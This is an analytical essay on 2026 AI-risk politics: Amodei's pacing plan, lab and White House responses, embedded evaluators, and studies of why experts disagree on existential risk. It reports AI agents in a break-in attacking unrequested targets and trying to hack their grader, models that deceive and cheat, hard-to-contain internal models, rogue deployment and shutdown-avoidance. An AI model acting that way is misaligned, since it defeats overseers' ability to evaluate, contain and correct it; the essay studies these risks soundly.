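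### Was the resignation organised?

Parker Thayer, a researcher, soon argued on X that Coxon's thread was the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Musk agreed, writing that people had long been laying the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" and that Coxon was only the match that lit the fire.

According to Ough, Thayer's first piece of evidence was that "AI doomers" had shared the posts within minutes, when sharing does most to make X's algorithm spread them. A planned campaign would produce that pattern, but so would a spontaneous post by someone whose followers work in AI safety, since they would see it first and care about it most.

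He also pointed out that these people draw on the same funders as the labs, since Moskovitz and Tallinn had put money into both AI safety work and Anthropic. The connection is real, but it is an odd motive for this operation. Coxon told an enormous audience that Anthropic was gambling with their lives while the company was preparing to sell shares, and a law that regulated AI into oblivion would destroy the funders' investment. Other sceptics told Ough's second version of the story, in which the labs want costly rules that only they can afford. That motive is coherent, but it requires a much milder law than the one Thayer feared.

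Thayer also found the timing suspicious, because Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence and most members of Congress who responded to Coxon were Democrats. But after the Hugging Face break-in, it isn't very surprising that a bill and a resignation came in the same month.

Better evidence appeared on 24 September, when the media company Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had also arranged in advance for Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, to give interviews that overlapped with Coxon going public. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the announcement to the forum Free Republic, and Smith (2026) covered the story for the conservative site RedState in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside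 Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

These claims come from unnamed sources. If the first is true, Coxon's denial was misleading, a fair reason to trust him less. But it would not show that anyone arranged the resignation, since someone whose posts had just reached millions of people might well accept help with scheduling. The claim about Soares matters more because it implies that the firm knew beforehand, but it depends on one person. A contract or payment dated before the resignation would settle whether the firm knew.

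Coxon's warning could be true even if the resignation was organised. His main charge was that the labs were racing towards something they didn't know how to control, and Hubinger, who was in a position to know, said he was right.

### What Amodei proposed

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a reply of sorts, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm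 could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He is asking for "pacing", which means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and compares the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. Someone who signed the 2023 letter might answer that governments could have used those three years to write the rules he now wants.

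His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order.

The first step is for every frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access, including offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He committed Anthropic to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.

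He considers this step the key to verifying the others. Evaluators inside two rival labs could tell each lab whether the other was keeping to a slowdown, as long as both labs believed them and the evaluators were free to report what they found.

In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to hold back better products could look like a cartel.

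The third step is agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. In his view, it would be harder to get governments to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body, and hardest to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He compares that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent, and argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

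The comparison with missile treaties is weaker than it sounds. Satellites could count missile silos, but it is much harder to see from outside how quickly a lab's models are improving one another. A country that exceeded a treaty's missile limit by 10% gained about 10% more missiles, but a lab that cheats on self-improvement might gain an advantage that keeps growing. The international step therefore depends on inspectors even more than the domestic steps do, and China would have to let them in.

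### What the other labs accepted

Musk said within hours that he agreed, and Altman followed the same day. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis also backed the call for a slowdown.

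Altman accepted the general aim and the first step but differed on the second. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting, ABC News reports. That may be the more eager position on safety standards, but a limit on speed is the part most likely to need the exemption. Without one, labs can share test methods or slow down individually, but they take a legal risk if they agree on how much to slow down. Altman gave no figure in his post for how much slower OpenAI would go.

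*Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he also wanted an agreement between Washington and Beijing, so he and Amodei held similar views on the international step.

Musk's support is harder to explain, since he had called the alarm a psy op days before. The two posts don't strictly contradict each other. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and also that activists staged a particular panic about it, and Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. A slowdown would also suit him commercially, because xAI was behind and Anthropic was ahead. Still, his first post encouraged people to distrust the warning he later endorsed, so people who believed that post had good reason to question his endorsement.

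A slowdown might help the company in the lead rather than those behind it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. A leader might want everyone to slow down. Suppose Anthropic is three units of capability ahead and every lab gains one unit a month. A rival needs three months to reach Anthropic's current level. If every lab halves its speed, the rival needs six months, and Anthropic can sell the best model for twice as long.

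That reasoning assumes that all labs improve at the same rate. But Amodei's first reason for slowing down is that AI has begun building better AI. If he is right, the lab with the best model should improve fastest, and a limit would take away its chance to pull further ahead, so Anthropic is giving up more than its rivals. If he is wrong, the slowdown protects Anthropic's lead and is also less urgent.

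Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to a handful of companies policing themselves. Amodei partly agrees, since he asks governments to require everyone to take the first step and to help with the second.

### Huang, Trump and Dreamforce

AI shares fell after the essay, which weakens the claim that calling for a slowdown excites investors. President Trump sided with the accelerationists. He phoned Huang while Huang was on stage and dismissed the alarm as a "hoax". ABC News listed his opposition, the labs' pursuit of profit and competition with China among the main obstacles to a slowdown.

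The executives disagreed again on 15 September at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco. Abril (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration* that Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, Altman asked for more rigorous security and Huang urged the industry to accelerate. Gonzalez saw a growing rift over regulation.

Huang argues that safety is an engineering matter and needs no new law. He has a point about the engineering. If agents get out of a test environment, it was badly built, and most of what Amodei wants to do with the extra time is technical research. A law passed in a panic might also require methods that are out of date within a year.

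But someone has to decide whether to wait for the engineers. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the report is accurate, people inside OpenAI had seen trouble coming, and the failure was a management decision of the kind that laws are mostly meant to change.

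Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to ABC News that the AI industry should measure success as airlines do, by arriving on time and not crashing. Aviation safety depends on engineering, but also on regulators who ground aircraft.

Huang replies that the market already punishes unsafe products. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said at the White House later that month. "Safety is how trust is earned." His argument is plausible for failures that customers notice and survive, such as a chatbot that leaks their data. It is weaker for the failures the doom camp fears, because a company can't learn from losing its customers if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. Huang thinks the idea of such accidents is nonsense, so he has little reason to want a law to prevent them. He and Amodei disagree about whether a law is needed mostly because they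 have long disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after Dreamforce, on 29 September, Huang and Amodei both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, for OpenAI, also signed it. The name comes from Trump, who ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

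The accord asks companies to check their models in four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, including any tendency to hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outsider checks it again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

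The accord creates no legal duties. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". According to Basu, Sacks treated the matter as finished and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

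Both men could easily be satisfied with the text. It includes a weaker form of Amodei's first step, since it doesn't require outside auditors to have an employee's access, and its regular meetings could grow into his second. It also mentions that laws might eventually make sense. But it lacks the limit on speed that was the purpose of Amodei's essay, so Huang could sign it without accepting anything he had argued against.

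The companies' other news that day suggested both caution and continued expansion. OpenAI showed developers a range of products that act more independently, including a personal assistant, while Altman said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The risk is an unusual one to list, but companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the warning isn't proof of unusual candour.

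### What the labs had done by December

Anthropic carried out its first commitment fairly quickly. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which it published on 15 October, says it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to demand redactions.

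The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, the subject that worried Amodei most. The scheme was intended roughly for this purpose, to let an outside team working in the company's offices question its judgement in public.

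METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of outside assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That makes sense for both safety and commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore still can't check Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but it now has a second opinion from people who have seen the data.

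OpenAI's matching promise is harder to check. The other two steps had produced less.

| Step in Amodei's plan | Position by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators inside each lab | METR at work in Anthropic; OpenAI had promised the same; six companies had signed up to outside audits |
| Common standards and limits on speed | Six companies had agreed to meet regularly about standards; speed limits were still a proposal |
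| International agreements | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

Altman said in September that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google, and there were later reports of talks on a joint safety body. No such body appears to have opened by early December.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei had moved some way from Altman's view that the labs needn't wait for legislation, though he also said Anthropic had begun following parts of the framework voluntarily. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely.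 He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

On 24 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

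Anthropic's reply matters for pacing because a lab can delay its public releases while its private models continue to improve, and those private models would help build their successors. A slowdown in public releases might therefore not reduce Amodei's first danger. Only someone inside the lab could tell whether work on its private models had slowed too, which makes the redactions more of a problem.

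The two labs cooperated most clearly on a narrower danger. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and the companies had told the government. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against models helping people develop new attacks.

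This cooperation was easier than slowing down. Both labs would suffer if somebody used their findings to break into banks, and neither gave up its place in the race by keeping them secret. It still suggests that personal dislike need not prevent cooperation when the danger is specific and the companies' interests coincide.

### New questions, and a new line

The September agreement shifted part of the debate to proposals. Before it, Amodei and Altman mostly argued in public about each other's honesty. Afterwards they disagreed about whether labs need an antitrust exemption, and METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Evidence can help answer questions like these. Karpf's objection also does not depend on the character of the executives involved.

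The change was smaller outside the labs. Thayer and Musk responded to Coxon's warning by asking who was behind it, as Sacks had done with Clark's warning a year earlier. Trump's "hoax" remark didn't address any proposal.

The camps also shifted. Altman, whom journalists had put in the cautious middle, was now calling for pacing, while Huang and Trump opposed it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, asked whether this was a turning point and noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. But even Huang signed the accord, which supported outside audits. By the end of September, the executives disagreed more about whether a government should be able to make labs slow down than about whether labs should check their models.

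Amodei meanwhile also faced opposition from people who wanted stricter limits than he did. Sanders wanted a ban, and some people inside the labs wanted training to stop, whereas Amodei wanted to continue at a speed he considered safe. Huang still sees him as a doomer, while an employee who thinks Anthropic should stop training today would see him as the person who decided to continue.

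## What experts disagree about when their arguments are compared

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, but LeCun did not. That October he complained on X that the other two were giving ammunition to companies that wanted to restrict open AI research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's p(doom) as 10% to 20%, Bengio's as 20% and LeCun's as less than 0.01%.

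Hinton argues that more control helps an AI achieve almost any goal, so a capable one is likely to seek control even if nobody asked it to. He adds that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that copies of a digital model can pool what they learn far faster than people can. Bengio worries most about agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal. Nobody yet knows how to make sure an agent's goals match those of its makers, and an agent that expects them to shut it down has a reason to deceive them. He wants researchers to build systems that predict and explain without having goals of their own.

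LeCun thinks this confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. He says that desire evolved in humans and that engineers needn't build it into machines. He also thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence and that engineers will make better systems safe step by step, as they did with jet engines.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now runs his own AI company, which is developing an alternative to language models. He therefore has a commercial interest in his low opinion of language models, although he held it for years before he started the company. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said this let him talk freely about the dangers of AI. All three men understand neural networks about as well as anyone does, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Researchers have tried to find its source by comparing experts' arguments premise by premise.

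### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared arguments from nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of interviews that often run for two or three hours. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then split each argument into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did this separately, and a third compared their answers and selected the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each.

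The models sorted the premises into five types: factual (what is or has been true), forecast (what will be true), causal (what leads to what), evaluative (what is good or bad) and definitional (what a word covers).

About three quarters of the speakers' conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models supplied on the assumption that the speaker's argument was meant to be coherent. Guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated but only about 9% of their factual ones, presumably because they thought their values were too obvious to mention.

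The study had 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. They rated the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk therefore contradict each other much more directly than those in the other two debates.

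The models then searched for root disagreements, the disputed premises that don't depend on any other disputed premise in the same argument. If two people disagree about whether a safety law is urgent only because they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, the arrival date is the root. Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its base rate, which is its share of all the premises in the two arguments. If people were equally likely to dispute every type of premise, the two columns below would match.

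| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Root disagreements were about forecasts roughly 2.4 times as often as forecasts' share of the premises would predict, and about facts roughly half as often. Causal claims and forecasts together accounted for two thirds of the root disagreements. This is fairly encouraging, because researchers can test causal claims and check forecasts against what happens, but they can't settle a conflict of values in either way.

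The claim in the paper's opening summary that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts" is slightly too strong, because nearly one in five root disagreements on existential risk was factual. The base rate also makes facts look less contentious than they might be. People often cite facts because nobody disputes them, so in almost any argument, factual premises would probably make up a smaller share of the disputed premises than of all premises.

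Comparing debates is safer, since that problem affects all of them. In the debate about jobs, forecasts made up almost half of the roots. In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions mattered more, because people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. However, that sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

Hinton and LeCun make arguments typical of their sides. The pessimists' most common story, told by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. Ten optimists said there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and others said that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed by people rather than evolved.

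### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The study examines one pair, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, in detail. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%. The two appeared on separate episodes and were not answering each other.

LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI system that tries to manipulate them, and he expects it to block such attempts the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also said that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead.

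Yampolskiy concluded that controlling a superintelligence forever is impossible, and compared the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing safety, he argued, would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He left unstated the premise that nobody has done this with any complex program. The software would also be changing itself and dealing with hostile people, and one fatal mistake would leave no second chance.

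The models found seven disagreements between the two men, and four of them would disappear if the men agreed on how gradually AI will become more capable. That forecast is one of three root disagreements. The second is causal and concerns whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one and make its failures recoverable. The third is whether the history of countermeasures tells us anything about mistakes people can't recover from. The study classifies the third as factual, but it could as easily be a forecast, which suggests that the percentages depend somewhat on how the models classified the disagreements. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, so they don't disagree about values here.

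LeCun could accept most of Yampolskiy's argument, since people fly even though nobody can guarantee that an aircraft will never crash. If advanced AI has a 1% chance each year of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If people can recover from such failures, this amounts to about one bad accident every hundred years, a better record than many industries have. If they can't, humanity probably won't survive the century. The two men could agree on the 1% and still draw opposite conclusions, which makes recoverability the most important of the three roots of the disagreement.

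The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how hard this is to settle. Yampolskiy can point out that the agents got out of a system their makers thought was secure, and LeCun that people noticed, stopped them and repaired the damage. Both would be right, since recovering from one accident doesn't show whether people would recover from a worse one.

### What the podcast study can miss

Fridman chooses his guests, and his interviews lean towards science and technology, so a study of speeches in Congress or of sermons might find more conflict over values. The guests also include few people who think the debate about extinction distracts from present harms, or at least the comparison has little place for them, because it sets optimists about extinction against pessimists.

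Language models did most of the work, including inferring what each guest had left unsaid. Two doctoral students checked the models' output for 30 speakers. In the latest version, they accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. But they checked the arguments against summaries that models had also written, so they could have missed an error in a summary.

Values might have mattered more if the study had focused on whether to build AI despite a given risk. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the answer to that question depends partly on how much people value the benefits. Most of the conclusions the study compares are instead about how dangerous AI is, and almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad.

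Koçak and colleagues say they studied stated reasoning, which may not be what led a person to an opinion. A chief executive with commercial reasons to play down a risk will still give causal arguments for doing so, and the models include only the arguments. The study therefore can't rule out self-interest, but it can show that the two sides have a real disagreement that would remain even if every speaker had selfish motives.

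### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

Their answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They preferred to build AGI sooner. In the second, people who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. AI safety researchers and academics differed sharply on whether we can always turn off a badly behaving AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 out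 of 5, meaning that most strongly disagreed, while academics averaged 2.93.

The clusters are groups of beliefs that tend to occur together, which doesn't mean that there are only two kinds of expert. At least a fifth of Field's respondents must have held a mixture of views, because 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. A person can think that a danger deserves attention and also that newspapers exaggerate it.

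Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. His main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Hinton's argument relies on this idea. The paper's abstract says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" it, but the results section contradicts this, giving 21% as the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. More than 37% had therefore heard of it, because some of the 63% had too.

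The corrected numbers still show that many experts don't know a basic idea in AI safety, but not that learning it would change their minds. The correlation between knowing the idea and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry about AI could also cause the familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about its dangers. Field gave his respondents a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed.

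His sample has weaknesses too. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people he invited responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part. He recruited most of the safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the respondents, so the differences between professions depend on a handful of people.

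### Eight weeks of argument

A much longer exchange is a better test of whether sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 participants who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find the questions that divided them. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in a 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

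Half of the participants were sceptics. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other half, who were concerned about AI risk, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and much other AI safety work, recommended many of the concerned group. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

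They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

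Even the small fall in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. This may have been the extinction statement of May 2023, which alarmed many other people.

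The two groups understood each other well enough to list each other's main arguments. Most participants on both sides said they were satisfied with their opponents, though three of the eleven concerned participants were not. Moderators had to step in only a few times, when discussions turned combative. The participants had no companies to promote in the exercise, and the report uses pseudonyms for them. The groups' medians still differed by more than a factor of 100, which is strong evidence that a large disagreement about AI can persist without rivalry or hostility.

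Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause one of a broader set of very bad outcomes, including a halving of the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

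The sceptics were also worried about AI, and several of them called a 1% risk of catastrophe unacceptably high. But they thought that the world usually changes slowly, that people would respond to early dangers, and that killing everyone is very difficult. That last belief explains only part of the gap between the two groups. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%.

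The groups also started from different assumptions about which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while one concerned participant said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned participant's point when they described their opponents' case.

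Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on whether one lists the steps extinction requires or the safeguards survival requires. Suppose extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance. The probability of all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Now suppose survival requires five independent safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Both sets of numbers seem reasonable at first glance, and the results are fairly close to the two groups' medians. Most of the disagreement is about which list to use, a choice made before anyone estimates a probability.

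### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how far a forecaster could expect its answer to move her estimate. They measured the change each possible answer would cause, weighted it by how likely she thought that answer was, and added the results. They used a logarithmic measure, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a rise from 15% to 18%.

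In one example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show a certain dangerous ability by 2030. If it does, her estimate of the risk of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer is worth about 2% as much to her as learning whether the catastrophe will happen, which was enough to count as a good question for the concerned group.

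The question whose answer was expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that AI models could make plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. But the expected narrowing was small, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 between a typical pair of opponents.

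Part of the reason is arithmetic. The median sceptic said that such a finding would raise her estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but she thought it very unlikely. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their likelihood, have to average out to her present one, so if the finding never came, her estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. Because she was already nearly certain, she couldn't consistently expect to change her estimate much.

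Other questions interested only one group. A theoretical solution to AI alignment would have cut the concerned group's median to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power, because they distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see actual examples.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the superforecasters as a whole raised their median to 5% by 2030, the median sceptic would go up to 1%. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would come down to 6%. Following peers in this way may be sensible, because a trusted colleague's change of mind is a sign of new evidence. It also means that an argument from the other camp has to persuade a group before it can persuade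 many of its members, which helps explain how two thoughtful camps can continue to disagree.

### What events have answered so far

Most of the questions run until 2030 and are still open. The clearest exception is whether an AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI proof of November 2026 appears to settle the question, although the study left the formal decision to a panel.

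The answer does little to resolve the main dispute. A yes would have left the sceptics' median at about 0.1%, and the concerned group's median would have been slightly lower after a yes than after a no. Both groups apparently thought that a machine's brilliance at mathematics would be weak evidence about whether it would kill people.

A prediction from the institute's earlier tournament is more awkward for the sceptics. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. The sceptics' case depends heavily on slow change, so this should make them somewhat less confident, even though winning a mathematics contest is very different from causing a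 catastrophe.

The evidence on METR's question has moved towards the concerned group's position, but not far enough to answer yes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. A yes would require more than this, including success at resisting shutdown in realistic conditions.

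The sceptics had also wanted to know whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. They gave this a 5% chance, against 30% from the concerned group. The study lists autonomous hacking as power-seeking behaviour, so the July break-in appears to meet that part of the condition. The two groups would probably disagree about whether stopping a set of agents counts as disabling the system. Even if the whole condition were met, the median sceptic's risk estimate would only have doubled, to 0.2%.

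### Two peaks or a spread

The podcast study and the adversarial collaboration both chose people from two sides, so neither can show whether experts in general fall into two camps. Surveys of ordinary AI researchers are more useful for that. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports what is still the largest such survey with detailed published answers.

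*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 of them who answered one version of the extinction question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, so it was broader than the question in the adversarial collaboration.

The median answer was 5%, so half of the researchers answered 5% or less, and their average was between 0% and 5%. For the overall mean to be 16.2%, the other half must have averaged between about 27% and 32%. Opinion is therefore lopsided, with many low answers and a long tail of high ones. This doesn't fit a field split evenly between people who dismiss the danger and people who expect to die, though the median and mean alone can't rule out a small second peak somewhere in the tail.

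Field's survey gives similar evidence. When experts rated on a five-point scale whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the standard deviation of their answers was 1.19. It would have been 2 if half had chosen each end of the scale, and about 1.4 if their answers had been spread evenly over all five points. This rules out a large split between the extremes, but the experts could still fall into two milder groups, one that somewhat agrees and one that somewhat disagrees.

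Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023, because the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites implies a median of at least 10%, though different wording could account for some of the rise. Who responds affects the results even more than wording does. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken, presumably because people who fear AI are more likely to attend.

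Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models, given the same question, produced a median estimate of 10%, with 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates are weak evidence about the risk because the models were trained on much of the same text, so their answers aren't independent.

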